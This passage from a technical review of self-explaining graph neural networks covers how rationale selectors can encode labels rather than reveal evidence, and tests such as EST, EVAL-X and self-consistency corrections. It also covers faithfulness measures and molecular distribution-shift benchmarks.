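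A model can still select only green or violet nodes and always be right. Its selector compares the numbers of red and blue nodes and picks violet if there are more blue ones, and green otherwise. Its predictor outputs 1 for violet and 0 for green. A reader of the rationales would conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive. A second model could swap the two colours and be just as accurate, while giving the same rationale for the opposite label.

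The selector must be able to count. Under ordinary message passing, a node without edges never receives a message, so the green node would get the same score in every graph. The networks in these experiments avoid this by adding a sum over all nodes to each update. This addition is unnecessary for molecules, because their atoms are connected and a few rounds of message passing carry information across much of the molecule.

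### Earlier cases in text and images

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* described the same problem for text in 2019. A selector could pick the first word of a review for one label and the last word for the other, or a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. In a negative review that compared a beer to swamp water, a model whose selector predicted the label before choosing words selected only ". looks", "no" and "no". The paper warns that giving the selector a predicted label makes such codes more likely, because the selector can then pass that label on through its choice of words.

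In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, an existing model with a selector and a predictor, on images of handwritten digits. The selector could pick only one of each image's 784 pixels, yet the predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's value gives very little information about which of ten digits an image shows, but the selector can encode the digit in the position of the pixel it picks.

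They also proved that the objective rewards encoding the label in the selection. The proof assumes that the input determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with every selected feature. The best solution then selects at most one feature per input, and it can select none because an empty selection can also indicate a class. If the input doesn't fully determine the label, the selector can encode probabilities instead, since each possible selection can stand for a different prediction. For example, the ten non-hydrogen atoms of 4-chloronitrobenzene allow 1,024 selections.

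A selector can also use a feature to decide what to select and then leave that feature out of the rationale. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. A heart scan might best predict the risk of death if the result is abnormal, and a chest X-ray might if it is normal. A selector can read the troponin value and then select only the scan or the X-ray. The predictor can infer from the selection whether troponin was abnormal, and the rationale never includes troponin, although it matters for every patient.

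In three synthetic tests, one feature decided which of two formulas produced the label. Three jointly trained models selected that feature for only 24% to 62% of inputs.

### A theorem for five graph models

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the objectives of five graph models allow such codes. The models are GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin, CAL and SMGNN, a 2025 model that penalizes the average node score. The theorem makes four assumptions:

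- The graph determines the label, without noise.
- Every graph contains the same *anchor nodes*, one for each class, like the green and violet nodes.
- The selector's scores take only two values. Selected nodes score 1, and the others score 0 in CAL and SMGNN or $r$ in GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin.
- The rationale contains at least one node.

Write $\phi(G)$ for the true label of graph $G$ and $z_y$ for the anchor node of class $y$. According to the theorem, the selector and predictor

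$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

reach the lowest possible value of the model's whole objective, including its penalties, averaged over the data distribution.

GSAT's prediction loss is zero because the model is always right. Its penalty is zero for each node that scores $r$ and $\log\frac{1}{r}$ for each node that scores 1. Since the rationale can't be empty, no solution can have a lower loss than one that selects a single node. CAL doesn't penalize size. Its complement classifier can give every class the same probability for any input, and its complement vector can be zero, so the code also minimizes all three of CAL's losses.

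The proof for GSAT leaves out the noise that the model adds during training. The predictor in the proof compares the scores of the two anchor nodes, which are 1 and $r$. If GSAT used binary coin flips with $r = 0.7$, both nodes would survive in 70% of draws, and in those draws the predictor could not tell the classes apart. GSAT's continuous weights can still encode the label, because a node with $p = 1$ always gets weight 1 and a node with $p = 0.7$ always gets less. But the second weight exceeds 0.95 in about one draw in nine, so the label is harder to read from the weights than the theorem suggests. A predictor that recognizes a real motif from its shape avoids this difficulty, which may favour real rationales in practice.

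Few datasets contain perfect anchor nodes, so Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to subgraphs that occur only in some graphs. Each class has its own list of subgraphs, no subgraph is on two lists, and every graph contains at least one subgraph from its class's list. Encoding the label with these subgraphs then gives an objective value no higher than the true rationale's, provided that the true rationale is at least as large as the largest subgraph on the list. For example, GSAT's penalty at $r = 0.7$, before weighting, is 1.07 nats for the three atoms of a nitro group and 0.36 nats for a single carbon.

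These theorems show that a code can be optimal, but not that training will find it. Many other solutions may be equally good.

### When the bottleneck prefers the code

The 2020 bottleneck objective can favour a code even when size plays no role. The example below is not in the papers, but it follows directly from the objective.

Suppose half the molecules in a collection are toxic. Half of these have group A and half have group B, while all the non-toxic molecules have group C. As in the earlier solubility example, the groups carry 1 bit about the label but 1.5 bits about the molecule, so at $\beta = 0.5$ they score 0.25. If the rationale is instead one ring carbon for toxic molecules and two for non-toxic ones, it carries 1 bit about the label and 1 bit about the molecule, so it scores 0.5.

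The true groups score lower because they reveal which toxic group a molecule has. The objective penalizes this detail as unnecessary, although a chemist would want it. The difference in score is $\beta$ times the uncertainty about the group once we know the label. That uncertainty is half a bit here, and it would be zero if all toxic molecules had the same group.

The true groups score lower as the number of causes grows. With four equally common toxic groups, they carry 2 bits about the molecule and score 0, the same as selecting nothing. With eight, they score −0.25, while the code still scores 0.5. The exact objective therefore favors the code over the true groups when a property has several chemical causes, as mutagenicity and solubility do.

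### The extension sufficiency test

Researchers can look for these codes by changing the graph outside the rationale and running the whole model again. Azzolin and colleagues propose the extension sufficiency test, EST, which measures the largest change in prediction over all graphs $G'$ that contain the rationale $R$ and lie within the original graph:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big),$$

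where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. A sufficient rationale should give a value near zero. There are usually too many such graphs to test them all. In 4-chloronitrobenzene, with the nitro group as the rationale, the other seven atoms alone allow 128 combinations. EST therefore samples:

1. Keep every atom in the rationale, and keep each other atom with probability one half.
2. Among the bonds that remain, keep those in the rationale, and keep each other bond with probability one half.
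3. Run the selector and the predictor on the result.
4. Repeat, and record the largest change in the prediction.

In their experiments, Azzolin and colleagues use 50 samples per graph. They reject a rationale if any sample changes the predicted class or makes the prediction highly uncertain, which for two classes means a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Older tests each make one kind of change, and a code can pass them. Take a graph with two red nodes, one blue node, and the usual green and violet nodes. The coding model predicts 0 and selects the green node. The older tests then give these results:

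- Deleting everything except the green node leaves zero red and zero blue nodes. Blue nodes still don't outnumber red ones, so the prediction stays at 0 and the rationale appears sufficient.
- Deleting only the green node leaves the predictor without its signal. It becomes uncertain, so the rationale appears necessary.
- Deleting edges doesn't change any counts, so the prediction stays the same.

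A score that combines the two node-deletion tests would therefore rate the green node as faithful. EST also tests graphs with both red nodes removed and the blue node kept. On these graphs, the selector picks the violet node and the prediction changes.

To compare the tests, researchers need rationales they know to be wrong. Azzolin and colleagues showed that someone who controls training can plant such rationales. Doing so changed accuracy on Mutag by at most 1.4 percentage points.

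The next table shows the percentage of these known-bad rationales that each test rejected, as a range over GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. Higher is better. The superpixel data are the MNIST-75sp digit graphs, and the text data are graphs built from short texts and labelled by sentiment.

| Test | Colour graphs | Superpixels | Mutag | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid−: delete the complement | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
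| Fid+: delete the rationale | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid−: delete edges in the complement | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf: swap the complement | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| CF: randomize the scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST is the only test that does reasonably well on all four datasets. Fid+ fails almost completely on Mutag because the predictor needs the coded atoms, even though they don't explain the label. This problem applies to necessity tests in general, so Azzolin and colleagues use EST to measure only sufficiency.

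A test that rejected everything would also do well in this table, so the paper also reports how often each test rejects rationales that contain all the relevant information. In the colour graphs, for example, such a rationale consists of all the blue nodes if blue is in the majority and all the red nodes otherwise. EST rejected 1% of these rationales on the colour graphs and 1% to 7% on the superpixel graphs. Suf rejected 76% to 93% on the colour graphs and 35% to 86% on the superpixel graphs, so its 99% on Mutag is poor evidence that it can detect bad rationales.

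### What EST misses

EST still passes about half of the known-bad rationales on the colour graphs, probably because of the sampling. For GSAT, more samples raised the rejection rate to about 65%. Suppose a graph has 60 red and 40 blue nodes. A random half of the nodes contains more blue than red about 2% of the time, so 50 samples have roughly a 60% chance of exposing the code. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, that chance falls to about one in a thousand, so codes are hardest to find in the graphs with the clearest labels.

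EST can also reject a good rationale, because its samples may differ from the model's training data. Azzolin and colleagues knowingly accept these false alarms.

Redundant rationales, which contain atoms that the prediction doesn't need, also pass the test. A rationale that covers the whole graph always passes, because nothing is left to delete.

EST also can't detect a prediction based on something absent from the graph, because it only deletes parts. Suppose a model predicts "mutagenic" whenever a molecule contains chlorine, and signals "not mutagenic" by selecting a ring carbon. If a molecule has no chlorine, deleting parts of it can't add any, so the ring carbon may pass every sample. Swapping in the complement of a molecule that contains chlorine would reveal the problem.

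### Codes after ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the three models with their usual objectives, without planting anything. They set SMGNN to prefer small rationales and reduced the fixed share of nodes that DIR selects. The table gives accuracy and the percentage of rationales that three of the tests rejected. It leaves out DIR on Mutag and the superpixels because DIR's accuracy there was too low for the tests to be useful.

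| Data | Model | Accuracy | EST | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour graphs | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Colour graphs | DIR, top 1% | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Colour graphs | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| Superpixels | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Superpixels | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Mutag | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Mutag | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
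| Text | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text | DIR, top 10% | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| Text | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The colour graphs are the clearest evidence that codes can arise without manipulation. In one run, SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes for label 0 and nothing for label 1. The empty selection itself encoded label 1, as one would expect from the proof by Jethani and colleagues.

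The theorem does not cover DIR because it selects a fixed share of each graph. But when that share was 1%, one run selected the violet node for label 0 and roughly one blue node for label 1. Reducing the share from 50% to 1% lowered accuracy by less than two points. In the text data, DIR often selected the comma and the full stop for negative texts, although Azzolin and colleagues had put one of each in every graph so that neither could indicate the sentiment.

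In the run that Azzolin and colleagues show, GSAT selected about one red node as the rationale for label 0 and about one blue node for label 1. The colours match the labels, but nearly every graph contains both red and blue nodes, so a single node can't show which colour is in the majority. The selector must have compared many more nodes than the rationale contains. EST rejected 58.7% of the rationales in this run, while Fid− rejected 0.9%.

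This fault does not always occur. On the superpixel data, GSAT selected the digit along with some background, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its rationales. SMGNN mostly selected background on the same data and still reached 87% accuracy. On the text data, SMGNN selected words that express emotion. GSAT passed every test there, but only because it gave all nodes a score near 1, which made the whole graph its rationale.

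The Mutag results matter most to chemists but are also the hardest to interpret. GSAT's rationales tended to highlight atoms such as carbon and nitrogen, and SMGNN's highlighted carbon and hydrogen. None of these elements is much evidence for or against mutagenicity by itself. Some of SMGNN's rationales also looked the same for both classes. Such rationales might encode the label weakly, or they might be parts of a real functional group that the selector only partly marked.

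EST rejected 64.5% of GSAT's rationales, which is good evidence that they often leave out something that affects GSAT's predictions, but weaker evidence that they encode the label. Atoms outside GSAT's rationale still reach the predictor with a lower weight, so deleting them can change the prediction even if the selector isn't encoding anything. We also don't know how often EST rejects good rationales on Mutag. The check on sufficient rationales used only the colour and superpixel graphs, because nobody knows exactly which atoms are enough to predict mutagenicity.

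### Training the predictor on random selections

REAL-X, proposed by Jethani and colleagues, prevents the predictor from learning the code. It trains the predictor on random selections that keep each feature with probability one half regardless of the input, so the choice of features carries no information about the label. It then trains the selector to find a small selection from which this predictor gets the correct label.

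EVAL-X uses the same idea to test rationales. A separate network learns to predict labels from random selections of the input, and then receives the rationales of the model under test. If the rationales contain real evidence, the network's accuracy should stay high. These are the results on the handwritten digits. INVASE is another jointly trained model, and BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X.

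| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. REAL-X and BASE-X share the same optimization procedure and penalty, so the 30-point gap between them probably comes from training the predictor separately. REAL-X also selected the deciding feature every time in all three synthetic tests. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08.

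An evaluator of this kind can learn how the selections encode the label if it is trained on them. *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that such retrained models can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the positions of the removed features. EVAL-X avoids this by training on random selections. But according to Azzolin and colleagues, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed that EVAL-X can easily be made to accept label-encoding rationales.

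GSAT's colour rationales show how this could happen. An evaluator given a single blue node should slightly favour "more blue", because a blue node is more likely to come from a graph with more blue nodes. Since GSAT selects blue exactly when blue is in the majority, the evaluator would be right nearly every time, and its accuracy would not show that the selector had counted the colours.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding as predictive power beyond what the values in the explanation provide. This covers the blue node, whose colour is weak evidence about the label but whose selection reveals it. Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X and two other scores, ROAR and FRESH, don't rank explanations without encoding above those with it. Their own score, STRIPE-X, does, using an additional model that estimates how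 much information the choice of features carries about the label. They used it to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

Azzolin and colleagues doubt that training on random selections will work for graphs. Deleting nodes at random can reverse the majority colour in a graph while the training label stays the same, so they consider the training signal contradictory. This objection seems too strong, because the predictor is supposed to learn how likely each label is given the remaining nodes, and mixed labels are part of that probability. Training on fragments is still a practical difficulty, since the predictor may rarely receive anything like a complete molecule.

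### Controlling the complement and the size

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a different remedy, a third network that tries to predict the label from the complement. The selector pays a penalty unless this network's loss exceeds the main predictor's by a margin $h$:

$$\max\{L_{\text{rationale}} - L_{\text{complement}} + h,\; 0\}.$$

If a selector picks only the green node, all the red and blue nodes stay in the complement, so the third network predicts well and the penalty is high. The paper proves that a rationale minimizes the full objective if it is short, predicts the label as well as the whole text does, and leaves a sufficiently uninformative complement.

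Like CAL's second loss, this penalty encourages the selector to move shortcuts into the rationale. Azzolin and colleagues raise this objection and add that DIR, which they consider similar, still produced codes. But DIR's complement classifier doesn't train the selector, so the comparison is weak and their results don't show whether the three-network method would work on graphs. Even if it did, a selector could include all the relevant atoms and still add a signal that is easier for the predictor to use.

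Sharing an encoder between selector and predictor, which *FR* proposed for text, does not by itself prevent the rationale from encoding the label. GSAT shares most of its layers, but when the label was the majority colour of a graph's nodes, it still selected a single coloured node as the rationale. The adversarial method A2I assumes that a class's true rationale occurs more often in that class than elsewhere. Azzolin and colleagues point out that this assumption is reasonable for words but may fail for graphs, since a graph with any number of red nodes can belong to either colour class.

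A simpler measure is to weaken the penalty on rationale size. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) interpret the 2026 findings as an effect of overly strong size penalties. They trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs and varied the penalty. Accuracy stayed between about 95% and 97% under weak penalties, then fell to 93% at a weight of 0.5 and 81% at a weight of 1. Under the strongest penalties, the scores of the motif's edges also began to vary with those of neighbouring edges, which suggests that the selector no longer identified the motif reliably.

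This supports avoiding extreme penalties, but the experiment didn't test for codes directly. CAL has no size penalty, yet a code is still among its best solutions. A weaker penalty also makes the selector less likely to leave out atoms that aren't needed for the prediction.

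## Ambiguous, redundant and unstable rationales

A label-encoding rationale works only if the predictor can attach any label to any fragment. If the predictor instead applies the true rule, it labels a fragment "mutagenic" only when that fragment meets the rule, so the rationale has to contain something relevant to the label. The rationale can still fail to show which rule the model follows, include edges the prediction doesn't need, or change from one run to the next.

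### One edge, two rules

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues assume a predictor of this kind, perfect accuracy and fully saturated scores. Under these assumptions, the losses of GSAT, LRI, GMT and GISST are each lowest when the rationale is the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction.

Consider a triangle, three nodes that are all joined to one another, and two possible rules for a positive label:

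- *Has an edge*: at least two nodes are joined.
- *No isolated node*: every node has at least one edge.

The triangle is positive under both rules, and under both the smallest subgraph that stays positive is a single edge with its two end nodes. But if we add a fourth node without edges, the rules disagree, because the graph still has an edge but now also has an isolated node.

When both rules give a graph the same label, any one edge is a smallest rationale under both if the label is positive, and any one node is if the label is negative. Someone who collected rationales from thousands of such graphs therefore couldn't tell which rule the model had learned.

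Some of these rationales are also misleading. For example, a graph with three nodes and one edge, between the first two, is negative under the no-isolated-node rule because the third node is isolated. Any one of the three nodes preserves this prediction as a rationale, because a connected node becomes isolated when the rationale leaves out its edge. The model could therefore select the first or second node, although a user would expect it to select the third.

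A stricter kind of explanation, the *prime implicant*, does distinguish the two rules. It is a subgraph that preserves the prediction no matter which parts of the original graph we add back, and that loses this property if anything is removed from it. For the triangle, one edge is enough under the has-an-edge rule. Under the other rule one edge fails, because adding the third node without its edges leaves it isolated. The explanation therefore needs two edges, which together touch all three nodes.

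Prime implicants have two drawbacks. Under the no-isolated-node rule, they must touch every node, so they grow with the graph. Checking one requires running the model on every subgraph of the input that contains the explanation, which is the set that EST samples from.

### Rules about motifs

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the smallest rationale is also a prime implicant when the graph is positive and the rule only requires some pattern to be present. If a molecule contains a nitro group, adding more atoms can't remove it. The result covers the motif benchmarks and much of the chemistry these models are meant for, but not rules about counts or about all atoms at once.

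The proof doesn't guarantee informative rationales for negative graphs. If a molecule is non-mutagenic because it has no nitro or amine group, any single atom preserves that prediction, and a chemist learns nothing from it. BA-2Motifs doesn't have this problem because each class has its own motif.

Even for positive graphs, the smallest rationale can leave out a cause. Dinitrobenzene has two nitro groups, and under a rule that requires at least one, the smallest rationale contains only one of them. Deleting that group leaves the other, so the prediction stays the same and the rationale's necessity is zero. Azzolin and colleagues prove that necessity is above zero only if the rationale overlaps every prime implicant, so here it must include part of each group. Because the faithfulness score combines sufficiency with necessity, the smallest fully sufficient rationale can still get the lowest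 possible score.

### A second channel for counts

Some rules don't fit into a small subgraph at all. No small set of nodes shows that a graph has more red nodes than blue ones. For such cases, Azzolin and colleagues add a second channel to the model. One channel is an ordinary selector and predictor. The other adds up the features of all nodes and applies a single linear layer,

$$\sigma\Big(W \sum_u x_u\Big),$$

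where $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$, $W$ is a table of learned weights and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If the features record each node's colour, the sum counts the nodes of each colour, and the weights can be read as a rule such as "more red than blue". A small network combines the outputs of the two channels, with a penalty that discourages it from using a channel it doesn't need. Everything trains together on the labels.

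To check which channel the model relied on, they switched each one off in turn. These are the accuracies with GSAT as the subgraph channel:

| Label depends on | Both channels | Subgraph channel off | Rule channel off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority colour | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Two red nodes and a cycle | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Motif (GOODMotif) | 93 | 34 | 93 |

The model used the right channel or channels each time. It also often did better on graphs that differed from those in training, such as graphs with more nodes. On the task with red nodes and a cycle, adding the second channel to SMGNN raised accuracy from 55% to 93% under one shift and from 75% to 98% under another. On GOODMotif, SMGNN's accuracy rose from 65% to 82% under one shift but fell from 62% to 43% under the other, which Azzolin and colleagues attribute to the general instability of models trained without any protection against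 shifts.

The second channel mattered less on real molecules. For mutagenicity and passage through the blood–brain barrier, the models relied almost entirely on the subgraph channel, and scores changed by no more than a point. On AIDS, a set of molecules labelled by activity against HIV, GSAT with two channels relied on the rule channel, and its F1 rose from 97 to 99, which is within the variation between seeds. A rule about the number of atoms is enough to classify these molecules. The number of atoms is unlikely to determine antiviral activity, so the dataset is probably flawed in a way that no highlighted subgraph would have shown.

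### Superfluous edges

Rationales are often too large. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai and colleagues studied why the same model gives different explanations when it is trained from different random seeds. They trace the differences to redundant edges, which are in the rationale but don't help with the prediction, and they blame this redundancy on weak limits on the rationale's size.

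Suppose the nitro group's three bonds determine the label of 4-chloronitrobenzene. A selection containing those three bonds can also include any combination of the other seven, so 128 different selections support the same prediction. Unless the penalty clearly favours the smallest selection, the random seed may determine which extra bonds get high scores.

The right penalty strength is hard to set. In their later paper on self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues give two reasons why the penalty tends to end up too weak. Graphs differ, so no single setting suits them all. Researchers also choose the setting by validation accuracy, which a few superfluous edges may not reduce. But a penalty that is too strong causes the problems described in the previous section.

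The redundancy paper addresses this problem by combining the explanations of several independently trained models. Suppose five models all give a nitro bond a score of 0.95, while a ring bond gets 0.9 from two of them and 0.1 from the other three. In those two models the bonds look almost equally important, but the ring bond's average across all five is only 0.42. Tai and colleagues report that combining models makes explanations more consistent and more accurate, although it doesn't remove the redundancy completely.

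Five models take about five times as much computation as one. An average across them also doesn't show how any single model reached its prediction, so it is more useful to a chemist looking for the relevant group than to someone checking a particular model. If all five models rely on the same shortcut, the edges in that shortcut will still have a high average.

### Running a model on its own rationale

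Explanations can also change within a single trained model. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the selector on a graph, weighted the edges by their scores, and then ran the same selector on the weighted graph. The scores often differed between the two runs. Edges in the expected rationale kept similar scores, and most of the changes were in other edges.

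With a hard mask, if the selector picks the same subgraph before and after the complement is deleted, the predictor receives the same input and must give the same prediction. A self-consistent rationale is therefore faithful in the sense that deleting its complement doesn't change the prediction. Tai and colleagues state the converse, that faithfulness implies self-consistency, but this doesn't hold in general because two different selections can lead to the same prediction.

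Self-consistency doesn't rule out label-encoding rationales either. The earlier model selects a green node unless blue nodes outnumber red ones. When its input is a green node alone, there is no blue majority, so it selects the green node again.

To train for self-consistency directly, Tai and colleagues freeze a trained model's encoder and continue training the selector and classifier with an added penalty on the difference between the two sets of scores. They report in their later paper that this usually helps. On Benzene, a dataset of molecules whose expected rationale is a benzene ring, agreement with the expected edges (ROC-AUC) rose from 90.7 to 92.8 for GSAT and from 77.6 to 88.7 for CAL.

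But a model can also become self-consistent by selecting everything. This happened on mutagenicity data to GAT, an attention model with no size penalty. Its average edge score rose from 89% to 99.99%, and agreement fell from 91.7 to 81.8. Restricting the model to its rationale now changed none of its predictions. That would normally count as perfect faithfulness, but it happened only because the rationale was the whole molecule. With a size penalty added, the average score dropped to 10% and agreement reached 98.3.

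### Why the scores change

The direct cause is message passing, which makes an edge's score depend on messages from the surrounding atoms. In the second pass those messages have new weights, so the scores change even though the model's parameters don't.

This doesn't explain why some edges stay stable. Tai and colleagues propose that the selector treats some edges as important and others as unimportant regardless of what surrounds them, and gives the rest scores that depend on their neighbours. Only the scores of this last group should change much in the second pass.

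To test this, Tai and colleagues returned to the SMGNN models described earlier, trained on BA-2Motifs with different size penalties, and compared each edge's change in score with the average change among its neighbours. Under weak size penalties, the correlation was higher for edges outside the motif than for edges inside it. As the penalty grew, the motif's edges became more dependent on their neighbours too, and at the highest setting their correlation could exceed that of the other edges. Accuracy also fell to 81% at this setting. They attribute both changes to the penalty's limit on the total score that the selector can assign, which eventually becomes too low to cover all the edges that the prediction needs.

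The budget explanation fits the fall in accuracy, but the three groups are harder to confirm. Tai and colleagues infer the groups from how the scores behave and acknowledge that they can't identify them directly in the model. Part of the stability may have a simpler explanation. Most of a motif edge's neighbours are other motif edges, which also score highly, so its surroundings change little in the second pass.

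### Correcting the scores with one extra pass

Whatever the cause, instability can help to identify superfluous edges. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be an edge's scores in the first and second pass. Tai and colleagues replace $m_1$ with

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a ring bond scores 0.90 and then 0.30, while a nitro bond scores 0.85 and then 0.83. The original scores rank the ring bond higher. With $\eta = 1$, the ring bond drops to 0.36 and the nitro bond stays at about 0.83, which reverses the order.

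The method needs no retraining and adds only 4% to 6% to the running time. With GIN as the underlying network, agreement improved in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. These are the results on two of the molecular datasets:

| Model | Benzene, before | Benzene, after | Mutagenicity, before | Mutagenicity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| CAL | 77.6 | 79.1 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
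| SMGNN | 84.4 | 88.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| GSAT | 90.7 | 92.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 |

The gains are modest, especially where agreement was already high. Applying the correction before averaging over five models worked better than averaging alone, so the two methods seem to fix partly different errors.

Lowering the scores also changes the predictor's input. Tai and colleagues therefore offer an optional step that retrains only the final classifier for ten passes through the data, and choose $\eta$ by the resulting validation accuracy. With this step, prediction accuracy rose in every case except GSAT on BA-2Motifs, where it was already 100%. The largest gain was 8 points. Some of the increase may come from the extra training.

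The correction can't detect an unneeded edge whose score is stable. If GSAT gives such an edge 0.7 in both passes, the score stays at 0.7, whereas Cai and colleagues' repeated selection would lower it.

### Why faithfulness measures disagree

An early study, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023), tested several self-explaining networks and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, by Azzolin and colleagues, reports that the predictors in that study seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own rationales.

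One problem is that deletion produces graphs unlike those the model was trained on. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that this can make the standard scores Fid+ and Fid− misleading. They propose more robust versions, including RFid+ and RFid−, which delete random parts of the rationale or the complement instead of all of it.

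Another problem is that the measures allow different changes to the graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that this choice can move a sufficiency or necessity score across its entire range. In an experiment on Motif2, they measured the sufficiency of three models' rationales with two tests, where higher scores are better. One was the test described earlier, which swaps complements and removes random edges from them. The other only removed a fixed number of edges.

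| Data | Change to the complement | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Replace and remove edges | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Familiar | Remove edges only | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| Shifted | Replace and remove edges | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| Shifted | Remove edges only | 88 | 79 | 86 |

On familiar data, LECI ranks first under one measure and GSAT under the other. On shifted data, CIGA and LECI swap first and second place. These reversals rest on differences of two or three points, with standard deviations of up to nine, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. The choice of data changed the rankings more, with CIGA clearly last on familiar data but first or second on shifted data. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the changes allowed and the graphs used. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a company required to certify its explanations could otherwise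 choose the settings that give them the best scores.

Common necessity scores fail to penalize superfluous edges. If only the three bonds of the nitro group matter in 4-chloronitrobenzene, a rationale of just those three bonds scores the same as one of all ten.

- Fid+ deletes the whole rationale. The nitro bonds disappear in both cases, so both rationales get credit for them.
- RFid+ deletes each bond in the rationale with a fixed probability. At 30%, it hits at least one nitro bond 66% of the time, again for both rationales.
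- Deleting exactly two bonds from the rationale always hits a nitro bond when there are only three to choose from, but only 53% of the time when there are ten.

Azzolin and colleagues therefore recommend deleting a fixed number of edges, set as a share of the average graph size in the dataset. The number shouldn't depend on the size of the rationale, because a larger rationale would then lose more edges and the advantage would disappear. It also shouldn't depend on the size of the particular graph. If a rationale has two edges, one of them relevant, and the test deletes a number of them equal to 10% of the graph's edge count, it will delete the relevant edge half the time in a graph of 10 edges and every time in a graph of 20.

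They compared the measures on GSAT's rationales for Motif2, taking first the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%. RFid+ rose from 18 to 21, so the larger rationale scored slightly higher, while the corrected score fell from 54 to 34. The number of edges deleted was 30% of the average graph's edges. In a graph of average size, this deletes the entire smaller rationale but only a third of the larger one.

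Even a well-designed measure can give a high score to an uninformative explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if an ordinary network gives every distinct graph its own internal vector, the only strictly faithful explanation of its prediction is the whole graph, because any smaller one leaves out something that affects the output. A model with a selector can avoid this, but only if it keeps the unselected part of the graph from influencing the prediction, which the four design choices described earlier are meant to do.

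## Accuracy under distribution shift on molecular benchmarks

Chemists often want predictions for compounds unlike any they have tested. Chen and colleagues, who developed GMT, argue that a prediction based only on the subgraph that causes the label should stay correct for such compounds. On real molecules, most gains over ordinary training have been small, and some gains in one paper become losses in another.

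### How the benchmarks create a shift

Two benchmarks supply most of the evidence. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits three molecular datasets by scaffold and by size. GOOD-HIV is a new split of Molhiv. GOOD-PCBA has 128 yes-or-no assays, with only 1.4% of the labels positive, and the task in GOOD-ZINC is to predict a solubility score. The benchmark creates two kinds of shift for each dataset.

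- In a *covariate shift*, the molecules change. Gui and colleagues sort them by scaffold or size and use different stretches of the sorted list for training, validation and testing. In the size split of GOOD-HIV, the training molecules have between 17 and 222 atoms, according to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), which leaves smaller molecules for validation and testing.
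- In a *concept shift*, the same scaffolds or sizes occur throughout, but their relation to the label changes. Gui and colleagues create this by selection. For example, a large molecule might be likely to enter the training set if it is active and the test set if it is inactive.

*DrugOOD* (2022) draws on ChEMBL, a database of measurements taken mainly from medicinal chemistry articles. The task is to predict whether a compound acts on its protein target more strongly than a threshold, usually the median of the dataset. *DrugOOD* has separate datasets for different measurements, such as IC50 (the concentration that halves the target's activity) and EC50 (the concentration that gives half the maximum effect). The strictest IC50 version has 95,236 data points from 1,324 assays.

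DrugOOD groups molecules by assay, scaffold or number of atoms, sorts the groups, and assigns about 60% of the data to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. It sorts assays by how many molecules they contain, but scaffolds by molecular size. The scaffold split therefore changes molecular size too, so a fall in accuracy may not come from the new scaffolds. The scaffold groups are also small, averaging fewer than three data points each (95,236 data points across 34,807 scaffolds).

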